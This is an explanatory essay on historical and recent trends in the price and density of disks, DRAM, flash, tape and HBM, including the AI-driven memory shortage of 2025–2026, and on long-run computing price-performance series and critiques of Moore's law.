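IBM's figures allow a rough check on the factor of seven. The average price of disk storage fell from 27.2 cents per gigabyte in 2008 to 10 cents in 2010, or 39% a year. At that rate it would have reached 1.4 cents in 2014, but it was 6.1 cents, about four and a half times as much. The exact factor depends on the starting rate, which is measured here over only two years. Part of the gap reflects the 2011 floods in Thailand, which disrupted disk production. Still, a gap of four to seven times after four years is too large for the choice of data to explain.

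Backblaze has recorded the price of more than 265,000 drives over a longer period. Its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte* (2022) gives an average of $0.114 per gigabyte in 2009 and $0.014 in November 2022. The average fell eightfold, or about 15% a year, halving roughly every 4.4 years. IBM's industry-wide average fell at almost the same rate between 2010 and 2016.

Backblaze's summary understates how fast prices fell. The company divides the total fall of 87.4% by the number of months to get 0.52% a month, but percentage changes compound. A price that fell 0.52% each month would lose only about 58% over the same period. The actual compound rate is about 1.2% a month. The company's figure of "over 9% per year" since 2017 has the same flaw, and the compound rate for that period is about 15% a year. Backblaze's purchases therefore show a fairly steady decline after 2009, much slower than in the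 years before.

Particle physicists also keep long purchase records, because their experiments need enormous amounts of storage. Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013), in *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, plotted what a million dollars bought for experiments at the European laboratory CERN and the American laboratory SLAC. Over three decades, the computing power a million dollars could buy doubled about every 1.3 years, and disk capacity grew nearly as fast. But a million dollars' worth of disks could perform only about as many separate reads or writes per second as two decades earlier, because the platters still turned at about the same speed.

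The physicists' data were compatible with a marked slowdown from about 2010 but didn't establish one. Butler and colleagues predicted a slowdown mainly because of the magnetic limit, the delays in new recording methods and the shrinking consumer market for disks as laptops moved to flash. They judged that thirty years of exponential growth in capacity per dollar were "almost certainly over" and advised laboratories to plan for a doubling every four years. At the old pace it paid to replace disks after three years, but at the new pace laboratories might keep them for eight or more. Backblaze later experienced a pace close to their estimate.

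### Memory, flash and tape

DRAM prices also began to fall more slowly, even though DRAM has no moving parts or magnetic grains. AI Impacts found that in McCallum's data, the price per gigabyte fell 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, after inflation, or tenfold about every five years. After 2010 it fell only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes fourteen years. By 2018, after eight years at the slower rate, memory was nearly ten times as expensive as it would have been at the long-run rate. The decline in the Objective Analysis prices, which averaged 33% a year over 1991–2019, slowed too, but AI Impacts didn't know where those prices came from, so they may not be independent evidence.

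Flash continued to improve quickly for longer because manufacturers began to stack cells in layers. For decades, chip makers had fitted more bits onto a chip by making each cell smaller, but further shrinking had become difficult. The chips that Fontana and colleagues described in 2017 had 40 layers and stored three bits in each cell. A cell took up about eleven times as much area as a bit on a hard disk, but because the cells were stacked, flash stored about three times as much per square inch as a hard disk.

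Stacking layers saves money only if the factory can process many of them in one operation. Above about 64 layers, Fontana and colleagues expected manufacturers to build one group of layers and then another on top, repeating much of the work. Density could then quadruple without the price per bit falling to a quarter.

Unlike disks, magnetic tape has bits so large that engineers can still shrink them in the ordinary way. In 2017 a bit on standard LTO tape covered more than 200 times the area of a bit on a disk, and tape makers could reuse heads and materials that the disk industry had already developed. A laboratory demonstration described by IBM (2024) reached 317 billion bits per square inch, while an LTO-10 cartridge in 2025 stored about 20 billion per square inch. Tape is in effect repeating the progress that disks made a couple of decades earlier, before they reached their thermal limit.

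*Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026), an annual survey from IBM's tape division, compares the three media from 2012 to 2025. The table shows how far prices would have fallen from density growth alone, according to the formula above, and how far they actually fell.

| Medium | Yearly rise in density | Price fall this implies | Actual yearly price fall | Price per terabyte in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
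| Flash | 31% | 24% | 17% | about $70 |
| Hard disk | 8.5% | 8% | 13% | $15 |
| LTO tape | 19% | 16% | 14% | $2 |

Flash prices fell more slowly than density growth would imply, which fits the rising cost of each square inch of stacked chip. Disk prices fell faster than density growth would imply, partly because manufacturers put more platters into each drive and so spread the cost of its motor, case and electronics over more storage.

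The prices are not strictly comparable. For flash and disks, Lauhoff and Shahidi divide the industry's revenue by the number of bits it shipped. For tape, they use the cheapest cartridge on sale, assume that the customer compresses the data, and leave out the cost of the tape drive. They also report that disk density grew 8.5% a year, but a chart in the same survey gives about 11%. The lower figure matches the densities they report for the start and end of the period.

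Fontana and colleagues found that the price per gigabyte of rewritable Blu-ray discs stayed roughly level until their data ended in 2016. Manufacturers could add layers to a disc, but they had to produce each layer separately, so a disc with twice the capacity cost nearly twice as much. A chart of the lowest storage prices soon leaves out a medium like this, because other media become cheaper.

### Disks in 2026

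While they waited for heat-assisted recording, disk makers increased drive capacity mainly by adding platters. Between the 4-terabyte and 10-terabyte generations, the number of platters rose from four to seven or eight, which accounts for most of the increase in capacity. Toshiba (2025) announced a way to fit twelve platters into a drive about an inch high, for capacities of 40 terabytes and more. Adding platters is a poor substitute for increasing density, because each one requires more surface to be manufactured and another pair of heads, and the space inside a standard case is nearly used up.

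Seagate has shipped heat-assisted drives in quantity since early 2025 and has begun shipping a 40-terabyte model, Rosenthal reports in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). His earlier post, *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), put the delay between laboratory demonstration and deployment at 23 years, but the 2026 post gives 14 years, perhaps counting from a later demonstration. Heat-assisted drives reached customers about twenty years after perpendicular recording did, and more than a decade after growth in disk density had slowed.

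Kurzweil expects a new paradigm to take over when the old one matures. This happened with disks when magnetoresistive heads and perpendicular recording arrived soon enough to keep density rising quickly. Heat-assisted recording also works, but it came too late to prevent a long period of slow growth. Lauhoff and Shahidi see no viable alternative to flash, disk and tape within ten years. DNA storage, which encodes data in synthetic molecules, is extremely dense, but Rosenthal calculates on DSHR's Blog that even on an optimistic estimate it costs more than ten million times as much as tape.

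Progress may be speeding up. The highest density in a shipped disk rose 18%, from about 1,800 billion bits per square inch in 2024 to about 2,130 billion in 2025. One year of approximate figures can't establish a trend, but Rosenthal expects some acceleration because technologies tend to improve fastest when they are young. Seagate has a roadmap to 100 terabytes per drive, though Rosenthal warns that it may take longer than the company projects. StorageNewsletter published a roadmap that showed 50-terabyte drives arriving by 2026 or 2027.

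Even the industry's plans don't include a return to the pace of the 1990s. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2025), the previous edition of IBM's survey, compares actual density growth since 2012 with published roadmaps. Disk density had grown 8% a year, and the roadmap called for 15%. The figures were 33% and 43% for flash, and 27% and 28% for tape. If disk makers met their target and the cost per square inch stayed the same, prices would fall 13% a year, about as fast as they have fallen since 2012.

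The decline in disk prices had nearly stopped before the shortage of 2025–2026 pushed retail prices up. IBM's average price for disks was $16 per terabyte in 2023 (Lauhoff and Decad, 2024), $16 in 2024 and $15 in 2025. Flash rose from $50 to $75 per terabyte between 2023 and 2024.

### One rate or several?

The table below gives the rates for each medium. Only the DRAM rates are adjusted for inflation, which makes them a few percentage points higher than they would be unadjusted. Some periods overlap because the sources use different years.

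| What changed | Period | Yearly change | Years to double density or halve price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk density | 1956–1971 | +50% | 1.7 | Computer History Museum |
| Disk density | 1971–1991 | about +25% | 3.1 | Computer History Museum |
| Disk density | 1990s | +60% | 1.5 | Grochowski and Halem |
| Disk density | around 2002 | +100% | 1.0 | Grochowski and Halem |
| Disk density | 2003–2011 | +39% | 2.1 | Fontana and colleagues |
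| Disk density | 2012–2025 | +8.5% | 8.5 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |
| Disk price | three decades to 2013 | about −40% | about 1.3 | Butler and colleagues |
| Disk price | 2009–2022 | about −15% | 4.4 | Backblaze |
| Disk price | 2012–2025 | −13% | 5.0 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |
| DRAM price | 1957–2018 | −36% | 1.5 | AI Impacts |
| DRAM price | 2010–2018 | −15% | 4.3 | AI Impacts |
| Flash price | 2008–2016 | −25% | 2.4 | Fontana and colleagues |
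| Flash price | 2012–2025 | −17% | 3.7 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |
| Tape price | 2008–2016 | −19% | 3.3 | Fontana and colleagues |
| Tape price | 2012–2025 | −14% | 4.6 | Lauhoff and Shahidi |

A constant growth rate describes disk density reasonably well from 1957 to 2015, because fast and slow periods roughly offset each other, but it is a poor guide to any particular decade. The Computer History Museum calculates that density grew 41% a year over that period, from 2,000 bits per square inch to 1 trillion. Actual density was about three times what constant growth at that rate would have produced by 1971, about half by 1991 and about four times by 2004. Those differences are small compared with the 500-million-fold growth over the whole period.

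Disk density fell behind the 41%-a-year trend after 2015. Another ten years at that rate would have brought it to more than 30 trillion bits per square inch by 2025, about fifteen times what the best disks achieved. A burst of faster growth could in principle close the gap, as the burst of the 1990s made up for the slow years before it, but returning to the trend by 2035 would take growth of about 85% a year for a decade, compared with 15% in the industry's roadmap.

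## Does a price curve measure technology or the market for it?

Disk density grew quickly in 2025, but disks then became much more expensive. In *How much more expensive are RAM, SSDs and HDDs*, Buchmann (2026) compared the prices of popular products at a Swiss online retailer and found that hard disks cost 94% more in August 2026 than a year earlier.

A price chart combines density, production cost and the price that buyers pay. Density is what engineers can build. Production cost is what a manufacturer spends on each gigabyte. It depends on density but also on the price of factories and the number of manufacturing steps, so it can stay level while density rises, as it did for Blu-ray discs. The price adds whatever margin the market allows:

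price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Micron, one of the three large makers of DRAM, had a gross margin of 86.8% in its quarter to August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Its products therefore sold for about 7.6 times what they cost to make. At a 40% margin, the same products would have sold for 78% less, with no change in technology.

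### Why memory prices swing

Memory makers can't quickly produce more when demand rises. A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026*, and takes years to build and equip. Several companies plan to open new DRAM capacity in 2027, but TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) forecasts little extra output from it before 2028, because the makers still have to install equipment and each batch of chips takes a long time to process. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, is the source of much of the published data on memory prices.

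Demand is slow to adjust too. A company that builds servers or laptops needs a certain amount of memory in each one and will pay far more before it does without. Suppose that doubling the price makes buyers cut their purchases by only 7%. Economists would call this a price elasticity of 0.1, and the price that brings demand into line with supply is then

P1/P0 = (Q1/Q0)^(−1/0.1) = (Q1/Q0)^(−10)

Here Q1/Q0 is the available supply divided by the quantity buyers wanted at the old price. A 5% shortfall in supply raises the price by 67%, and a 5% surplus lowers it by 39%.

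TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply fell short of demand by 1% to 2% in 2026. By this formula, a gap of that size would raise prices by 11% to 22%, far less than they rose. Either buyers are even less sensitive to price than the example assumes, or the estimated gap understates how much they tried to buy.

Stockpiling may account for some of the difference. Infobae's *El exceso de stock bajará los precios de la memoria RAM* (2026) reports an estimate by Lee Min-hee, an analyst at the South Korean firm BNK Investment & Securities, that DRAM shipments will grow by more than 38% in 2026 while demand grows by 24%. Companies that expect a shortage order more than they need, which makes the shortage worse. Later they use up their stocks instead of ordering, and prices fall faster than they otherwise would.

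Competition does little to smooth the cycle because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's memory, leaving few other producers to fill a gap. High prices tend to lead all three to expand at the same time, and their new factories may open after the boom has passed. Processor manufacturing is steadier, which TrendForce attributes partly to long-term contracts, according to Evertiq's *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market* (2026).

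### Earlier reversals

Memory has gone through cycles of glut and shortage for at least forty years. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reprints McCallum's table of memory prices, in which a megabyte drops from $880 in January 1985 to $300 that September. Part of the drop comes from comparing a small memory board with a larger one, but a glut caused most of it. The slump drove several manufacturers, including Intel, out of the DRAM business. When computer makers wanted more memory in 1988, the remaining producers couldn't supply enough, and prices more than doubled.

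In October 2011, floods in Thailand submerged disk and component factories and nearly doubled disk prices, but the disks on sale that winter were as dense as those of the previous summer. The floods also make it harder to tell when disk prices began to fall more slowly after 2010, because they came just as density growth was weakening. Density data can separate the two causes, which price data alone can't, and density growth was still slow years after the factories had reopened.

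DRAM prices rose again between 2016 and 2018, when cloud companies were building data centres. According to TechRadar, the market research firm Counterpoint puts the 2018 peak for server memory at about $1 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte). Prices later fell to between 20 and 30 cents per gigabit, though that range may also cover other kinds of DRAM. A trend line that starts or ends at the 2018 peak is therefore a poor measure of technological progress.

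### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

The latest reversal is much larger. Cloud companies first bought memory mainly for the specialised servers that train AI models. As more people used the models, they also bought large numbers of general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM. TrendForce reported in *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) that DRAM manufacturers had almost no stocks left by November 2025.

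The table gives TrendForce's estimates of the industry's revenue and of contract prices for large buyers. The later figures appear in Evertiq (2026), *DRAM prices surge* (Evertiq, 2026) and *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (Evertiq, 2026). Those for the third quarter of 2026 appear in 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Rise in contract price of ordinary DRAM on the previous quarter |
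|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | no figure |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | 45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | 93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | 58–63% (forecast) |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | no figure |

If the forecast for the second quarter was right, contract prices rose about 4.6-fold in nine months.

Counterpoint's figures for the third quarter of 2026 are similar. It reports revenue of just under $200 billion, up 369% on a year earlier, and an average price of $1.90 per gigabit. The number of bits shipped rose 4% from the previous quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元*. News reports often set this quarterly rise beside the annual rise in revenue, which makes it look as if the industry sold almost the same amount of memory as a year before.

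A fair comparison needs the growth in bits over the whole year. PC Gamer's *Terrible news, everyone* quotes a Counterpoint forecast that DRAM output would grow 26% in 2026. Revenue is bits multiplied by price, so if shipments grew by about that much, the average price rose by a factor of

4.69 / 1.26 ≈ 3.7

That would put the average price a year earlier at about 51 cents per gigabit. Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, compares the current level of about $2 with prices that "once sat at" 20 to 30 cents, so he is probably starting from an earlier low or a cheaper kind of DRAM.

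Flash manufacturers shipped 14% more bits in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier and took in nearly 400% more revenue, according to Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno*. The average price per bit more than quadrupled.

Some prices are hard to explain except by scarcity. In September 2026, a 16-gigabit chip of DDR5, the current generation of ordinary DRAM, had a contract price of $48, or $3 per gigabit. The older and slower DDR4 had become more expensive per gigabit, at $3.25, with an 8-gigabit chip costing about $26.

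Hard disks also became scarce, though AI servers need them less urgently than DRAM. TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026) reported that contract prices for disks had risen for five quarters in a row by June 2026, because manufacturers served data centres first and ran short of ordinary drives. In Buchmann's sample, prices rose by 121% for solid-state drives and 352% for DDR5 memory in the year to August. The price of a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose from about 200 francs to more than 1,100.

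Buchmann also noticed that the average amount customers paid for DDR5 memory had begun to fall slightly because they were buying smaller kits. The price per gigabyte had not dropped. A chart of the average price paid per kit would have made memory look cheaper during the shortage.

### How much progress did the rise cancel?

A price rise cancels a number of years of earlier decline. If prices normally fall by a fraction r each year, that number is

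n = ln(P1/P0) / −ln(1 − r)

A rise from $0.25 to $1.90 is a 7.6-fold increase. It cancels about 12 years of decline at the 15% a year that DRAM prices fell after 2010, or 4.5 years at the long-run rate of 36%. If the starting price is instead $0.51, the estimated average of a year earlier, the rise cancels about eight years at the slower rate and three at the faster one.

TechSpot's report that memory prices had returned to 2007 levels was based on a finding by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. Buchmann says Lemire compared average DDR5 prices with those of DDR2, an older generation. Neither article mentions an adjustment for inflation. If the dollar price per gigabyte was the same in both years and inflation averaged 2.5% a year, memory in 2026 was still about 37% cheaper in real terms than in 2007. If Lemire had already removed inflation, the dollar price was about 60% higher than in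 2007. "Two decades of progress" is therefore accurate for either the dollar price or the inflation-adjusted price, but not both. The phrase doesn't describe the technology, because 64-gigabyte DDR5 kits weren't available in 2007.

Even a 7.6-fold rise equals fewer than three of the nearly 29 halvings in disk prices since 1956. A change in margins of that size would alter the measured trend by about 4% a year over fifty years, but by about 50% a year over five. Margins can't explain why storage became hundreds of millions of times cheaper, so a price curve mostly measures technology over many decades, though it can mostly measure the market over five or ten years.

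### When will prices fall?

Flash prices have already begun to fall on the spot market, where traders sell small quantities for immediate delivery. By November 2026 they were about 20% below their mid-to-late October level, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*. Flash has six major suppliers, compared with three for DRAM, and many older factories can make only ordinary flash. Contract prices follow spot prices after weeks or months, and shop prices take longer. TrendForce expects flash contract prices to slip by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and then fall faster. But Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight through 2027, as UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* reports.

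TrendForce's main forecast is that DRAM prices will level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. In its scenario that is pessimistic for manufacturers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* lists the reasons, including weak sales of consumer electronics, smaller orders from Chinese cloud companies and the new factories due by 2028. Lee expects PC memory to become cheaper from the second half of 2027. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, quoted by TechRadar, points out that memory booms have always ended when new supply arrived, and he expects new supply in late 2027 or 2028.

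The manufacturers forecast a longer shortage. SK Hynix says it will last through 2030, and Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be tighter than 2026. Both profit when customers believe this and order early, so their forecasts deserve less weight than outsiders' forecasts. But they have also signed contracts that could delay a fall in prices. Micron has 26 agreements that require customers to pay for agreed quantities whether or not they take them, and it expects these to cover more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Almost half of all DRAM purchases in late 2026 fell under long-term agreements that cap the price, so the contracts have also kept prices from rising further.

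### A temporary shortage or a lasting change?

On one reading, the technology kept improving and prices will return to their trend once supply catches up. Micron's margin is good evidence for the first half. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 per gigabit, a margin of 86.8% implies a production cost of about 25 cents. The calculation is rough, because Micron also sells flash and its costs differ from its competitors'. Still, even if memory had cost nothing to make before the shortage, higher costs could explain at most 25 cents of the $1.65 price rise, and the rest went to the manufacturers.

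Output also kept growing, but customers wanted more memory than the industry could make. Counterpoint forecast 24% more flash in 2026, in addition to the 26% for DRAM. Manufacturers achieved much of the increase by moving existing factories to newer processes that fit more bits on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which they cut chips.

The second half of the claim is less certain, because prices could return to their old level without returning to their old trend. Suppose DRAM cost 25 cents per gigabit at the start of 2025 and would normally have become 15% cheaper each year. By the start of 2030 it would have cost 11 cents. To reach that level from $1.90, prices would have to fall by 94%, compared with the 70% to 80% they fell after the 2018 peak. Lower margins probably wouldn't be enough without a substantial fall in production costs, since 11 cents is less than half the production cost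 implied by Micron's margin.

On the other reading, AI now raises the cost of its own inputs, so prices will stay above the old trend. TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) that memory will take 47% of the capital spending of major cloud companies in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It also expects their total capital spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. If spending in 2025 is 100, memory would take 93 of the 198 spent in 2026 and 202 of the 297 spent in 2027. The amount left for everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall from 105 to 95 even as total spending rose by half.

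A forecast like this may be self-defeating, because prices will fall if cloud companies cut their orders. TrendForce noted in July that some of these companies were already spending more cash than they brought in, and it called the effect of memory prices on their plans a key variable to watch.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM beside AI chips, provides stronger evidence for a lasting change because it was becoming more expensive before the shortage. Ma and Patterson, both at Google, show that the price per gigabyte of an HBM stack rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, or about 16% a year, while that of DDR4 fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, or about 19% a year. They attribute the HBM increase to taller stacks of denser chips being harder to manufacture and package, and expect the two prices to keep diverging after the shortage ends.

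Newer HBM is also faster, but its price rose even after adjusting for speed. Ma and Patterson find that the price per unit of bandwidth, the rate at which a stack can deliver data, increased by the same factor of 1.35.

Their evidence has two weaknesses. First, the HBM prices come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, so the 2025 value was presumably a forecast. Second, ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports Counterpoint's finding that HBM prices in the second quarter of 2026 were lower than a year earlier, while ordinary DRAM prices had surged. Manufacturers had cut the price of the existing HBM generation, and the next one was late. Counterpoint expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027. Since HBM prices also depend on competition and the timing of new generations, two years of increases don't establish that production costs were rising.

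Even in a better market, HBM would cost more to make than ordinary DRAM, because a gigabyte of it takes up three to four times as much wafer area. Both are made in the same factories. Suppose a manufacturer moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, at 3.5 times the area per bit. It then makes 90 + 10/3.5 ≈ 93 bits for every 100 it made before. With the elasticity assumed earlier, a 7% shortfall would roughly double the price. Demand for AI chips can therefore make laptop memory more expensive even if the cost of making each kind of memory stays the same.

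Manufacturers can also move capacity from HBM back to ordinary memory. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the newest generation of HBM on sale, cost more than four times as much as DDR5. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) reported that, as DDR5 prices rose, TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3e in early 2026 and manufacturers to shift capacity back to it.

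A temporary shortage fits the evidence better for disks, flash and ordinary DRAM, because margins account for most of the rise in DRAM prices and flash prices have already started to fall. The case for a lasting change is stronger for HBM, and slower growth in the capacity of DRAM chips also lends that case some support. Ma and Patterson note that DRAM makers used to quadruple the capacity of a chip every three to six years, but that quadrupling it from the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten. Slower growth in density would make prices fall more slowly over the long run, even with ample factory capacity.

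The new factories will provide a better test after 2028. If DRAM then falls well below 20 cents per gigabit while manufacturers earn ordinary margins, the old decline in production costs has continued through the shortage. If it settles at 40 or 50 cents with margins near 40%, memory has become more expensive to make. High prices with high margins would mean that demand still exceeded supply, and would be little evidence about the technology. For HBM, the test requires contract prices per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth across several generations, and manufacturers keep those prices confidential.

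## Do computing-power curves show the same pattern?

Computing power shows broadly the same pattern. It also became cheaper in bursts, with the fastest decline in the 1990s and a slowdown afterwards. The long computing curves are harder to build than the storage curves, though, because no single unit measures what a computer can do, as the gigabyte does for storage.

### Comparing a clerk with a computer

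The most careful long series comes from *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. It covers 253 devices, from pencil and paper to personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus defines computing power as the number of times a device can complete a standard set of calculations in a given time. One unit is roughly the power of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

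No single set of calculations suits every device, so he links several measures in sequence. For early machines he uses the time to add numbers. In a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, an adding-machine maker, a clerk took nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine, so the machine counts as six times as powerful. For computers built between the Second World War and about 1975 he uses formulas based on their specifications, and for later ones he uses test programs that play chess, compress files or simulate the spread of pollution. If a computer is a thousand times as fast as an adding machine on one measure, it counts as 6,000 times as powerful as the clerk, even though no test compared the two directly.

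The choice of formula affects the result. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated how much information a machine handles per second:

power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The word length is the number of bits the machine handles at once, and the denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For a machine with 1,024 words of memory, a word length of 32 bits, an addition time of 1 microsecond and a multiplication time of 5 microseconds, the numerator is 6 + 10 + 16 = 32 and the denominator is 1.5 microseconds, which gives about 21 million bits per second. Doubling the memory raises the result by only 3%. Nordhaus also uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of RAND, in which doubling the memory doubles the machine's score.

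The mix of machines also affects the trends. Nordhaus compares the median device of each decade, and the median device of the 1980s had half the memory of the 1970s one, probably because small personal computers had joined the large machines in his sample. Between those decades, median computing power grew by only about 8% a year, while the cost per unit of computing power fell by about 25% a year.

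Nordhaus converts a computer's purchase price into an hourly cost. He assumes 10% interest, 10% depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, before operating costs. A depreciation rate of 40% would be more realistic for many computers. It would multiply the hourly cost by 2.5, or 1.3 doublings, which is a small change in a series that contains more than forty doublings.

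His early figures are much less reliable than his later ones. He found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 of them, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. Much of his data for later computers, up to 2003, comes from McCallum, who therefore compiled part of the data behind both the computing and storage curves.

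### Four long series and their rates

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) has one of the earliest of these charts. In it, the computing power a dollar buys grows about a thousandfold every twenty years from the start of the twentieth century, or one doubling every two years. Kurzweil sees "double" exponential growth in similar data. His 2001 essay puts the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he was writing.

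Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft, divided the history of computing price-performance into three periods in his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?* (Gray, 1999). He measured price-performance by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then dividing by what the system cost over three years. It doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years with separate transistors and other discrete electronics, and every year once manufacturers put very large numbers of transistors on a chip.

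The table compares these series with Nordhaus's. He gives continuous growth rates between the medians of successive periods, so the halving time is 0.693 divided by the rate.

| Series | Period | Years to double price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1900 to the 1980s | 2 |
| Kurzweil | 1910–1950 | 3 |
| Kurzweil | 1950–1966 | 2 |
| Kurzweil | around 2001 | 1 |
| Gray | 1890–1960 | 7 |
| Gray | 1955–1985 | 2.3 |
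| Gray | 1985–1999 | 1 |
| Nordhaus | late 19th century to 1900–1939 | 63 |
| Nordhaus | 1940s to 1960s | 1.6–1.8 |
| Nordhaus | 1960s to 1980s | 2.2–2.4 |
| Nordhaus | 1980s to 2000–2006 | 0.9–1.1 |

The series agree well after 1985 but hardly at all before 1940. One likely reason for the early disagreement is that Nordhaus includes operating costs, and an adding machine still needed a clerk to press the keys. By his figures, a calculation in 1900–1939 cost a fifth as much as it had by hand, close to the sixfold saving of time in the Burroughs comparison. A chart based only on the price and speed of the machines would show more progress.

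The later agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gray lists Moravec among his sources and Nordhaus uses some of Moravec's estimates.

Nordhaus's data do show acceleration, but in steps. His statistical test puts the largest break in the trend at 1944, although it can't distinguish that year from the years around it. Progress later slowed, to only 22% a year in the 1970s according to his regression, and then sped up again in about 1985. Kurzweil's feedback loop, by contrast, implies a rate that rises more or less continuously.

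The average growth rate over the whole record depends heavily on the starting year. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), an earlier draft of the 2007 paper, gives compound growth of 30% to 35% a year since 1900. The 2007 paper starts in 1850, and its figures work out to about 21% a year because the extra half century of very slow progress lowers the average.

Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to both hardware, which improved by 60% a year, and software, which improved by 40%. With hardware alone, each doubling would have taken 18 months. But new software can also slow computers down. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore remarked in 1997 that many tasks took longer on his new 196-megahertz computer with Windows 95 than on an old 60-megahertz one with Windows 3.1. A chart of calculations per dollar would still show a large improvement between those two computers.

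### Tuomi's attack on Moore's law

*The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, a 2002 paper by the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi, is the best-known critique of these curves. Tuomi argues that people stretched Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip into broader claims without checking the data at each stage. Later writers claimed that processor power doubled every 18 months, then that the power of a whole computer did, and finally that the price of computing halved in the same time.

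The 18-month figure didn't come from Moore, who later told an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." In 1965 he expected the number of components on the cheapest type of chip to double every year. In 1975 he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years, because he thought clever design had little left to contribute. By his calculation, larger chips had multiplied the count by about 20 since 1959, finer components by 32, and design by the remaining factor of 100.

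Mollick (2006) similarly concludes that Moore's law looks accurate over forty years partly because people revised it whenever the industry changed, making it a succession of different laws. Mollick and Tuomi disagree about the original forecast of 65,000 components by 1975. Mollick calls it "quite accurate", while Tuomi says it was wrong, because Moore's own chart placed the most complex chip of 1975 at about 32,000. The difference is one doubling out of ten, which is a small error for a ten-year forecast but still a factor of two.

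Tuomi then tests the popular version, doubling every 18 months, against Intel's processors. The first, in 1971, had 2,250 transistors, and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, while a two-year doubling time gives 52 million, which is close to the actual count. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives a growth rate of 34% a year for nearly the same figures. This must be a continuous rate, equivalent to doubling every two years, because 34% compounded annually would yield only about 11 million transistors.

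The doubling time varied widely around the two-year average. Tuomi finds a doubling time of 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared, and 54 months within the early Pentium families. Transistor counts then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors, and a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with memory accounting for most of the increase.

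Tuomi's evidence on prices contains a mistake. Economists who adjusted computer prices for quality had found that they fell 20% to 30% a year up to about 1990, which Tuomi converts into halving times of 45 and 32 months. Those are the doubling times for something that grows by 20% or 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in 23. Even the corrected times are longer than 18 months, so his conclusion holds for the period before 1990.

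The pattern doesn't hold for the late 1990s. Ernst Berndt and his co-authors, whom Tuomi cites, found that quality-adjusted desktop prices fell by 41% a year between 1994 and 1999, halving every 16 months. Estimates by other methods for roughly the same years range from a fall of more than 30% a year to a rise in prices. Nordhaus's figures imply a fall of about 52% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s.

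Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Quality-adjusted indexes value an improvement at what buyers will pay for it, and few buyers pay twice as much for a computer that is twice as fast. Nordhaus counts calculations. His measure is better for forecasting AI, which needs enormous numbers of calculations, while quality-adjusted indexes are better for estimating how much computers have added to the economy.

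Tuomi extended his criticism to Kurzweil's own data in a 2003 working paper, *Kurzweil, Moore, and Accelerating Change*. Kurzweil replied the same year in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* that growth is exponential whichever doubling time one prefers. He added that his argument doesn't rest on Moore's law. He had already told Edge that shrinking transistors were the fifth paradigm to bring exponential growth to computing.

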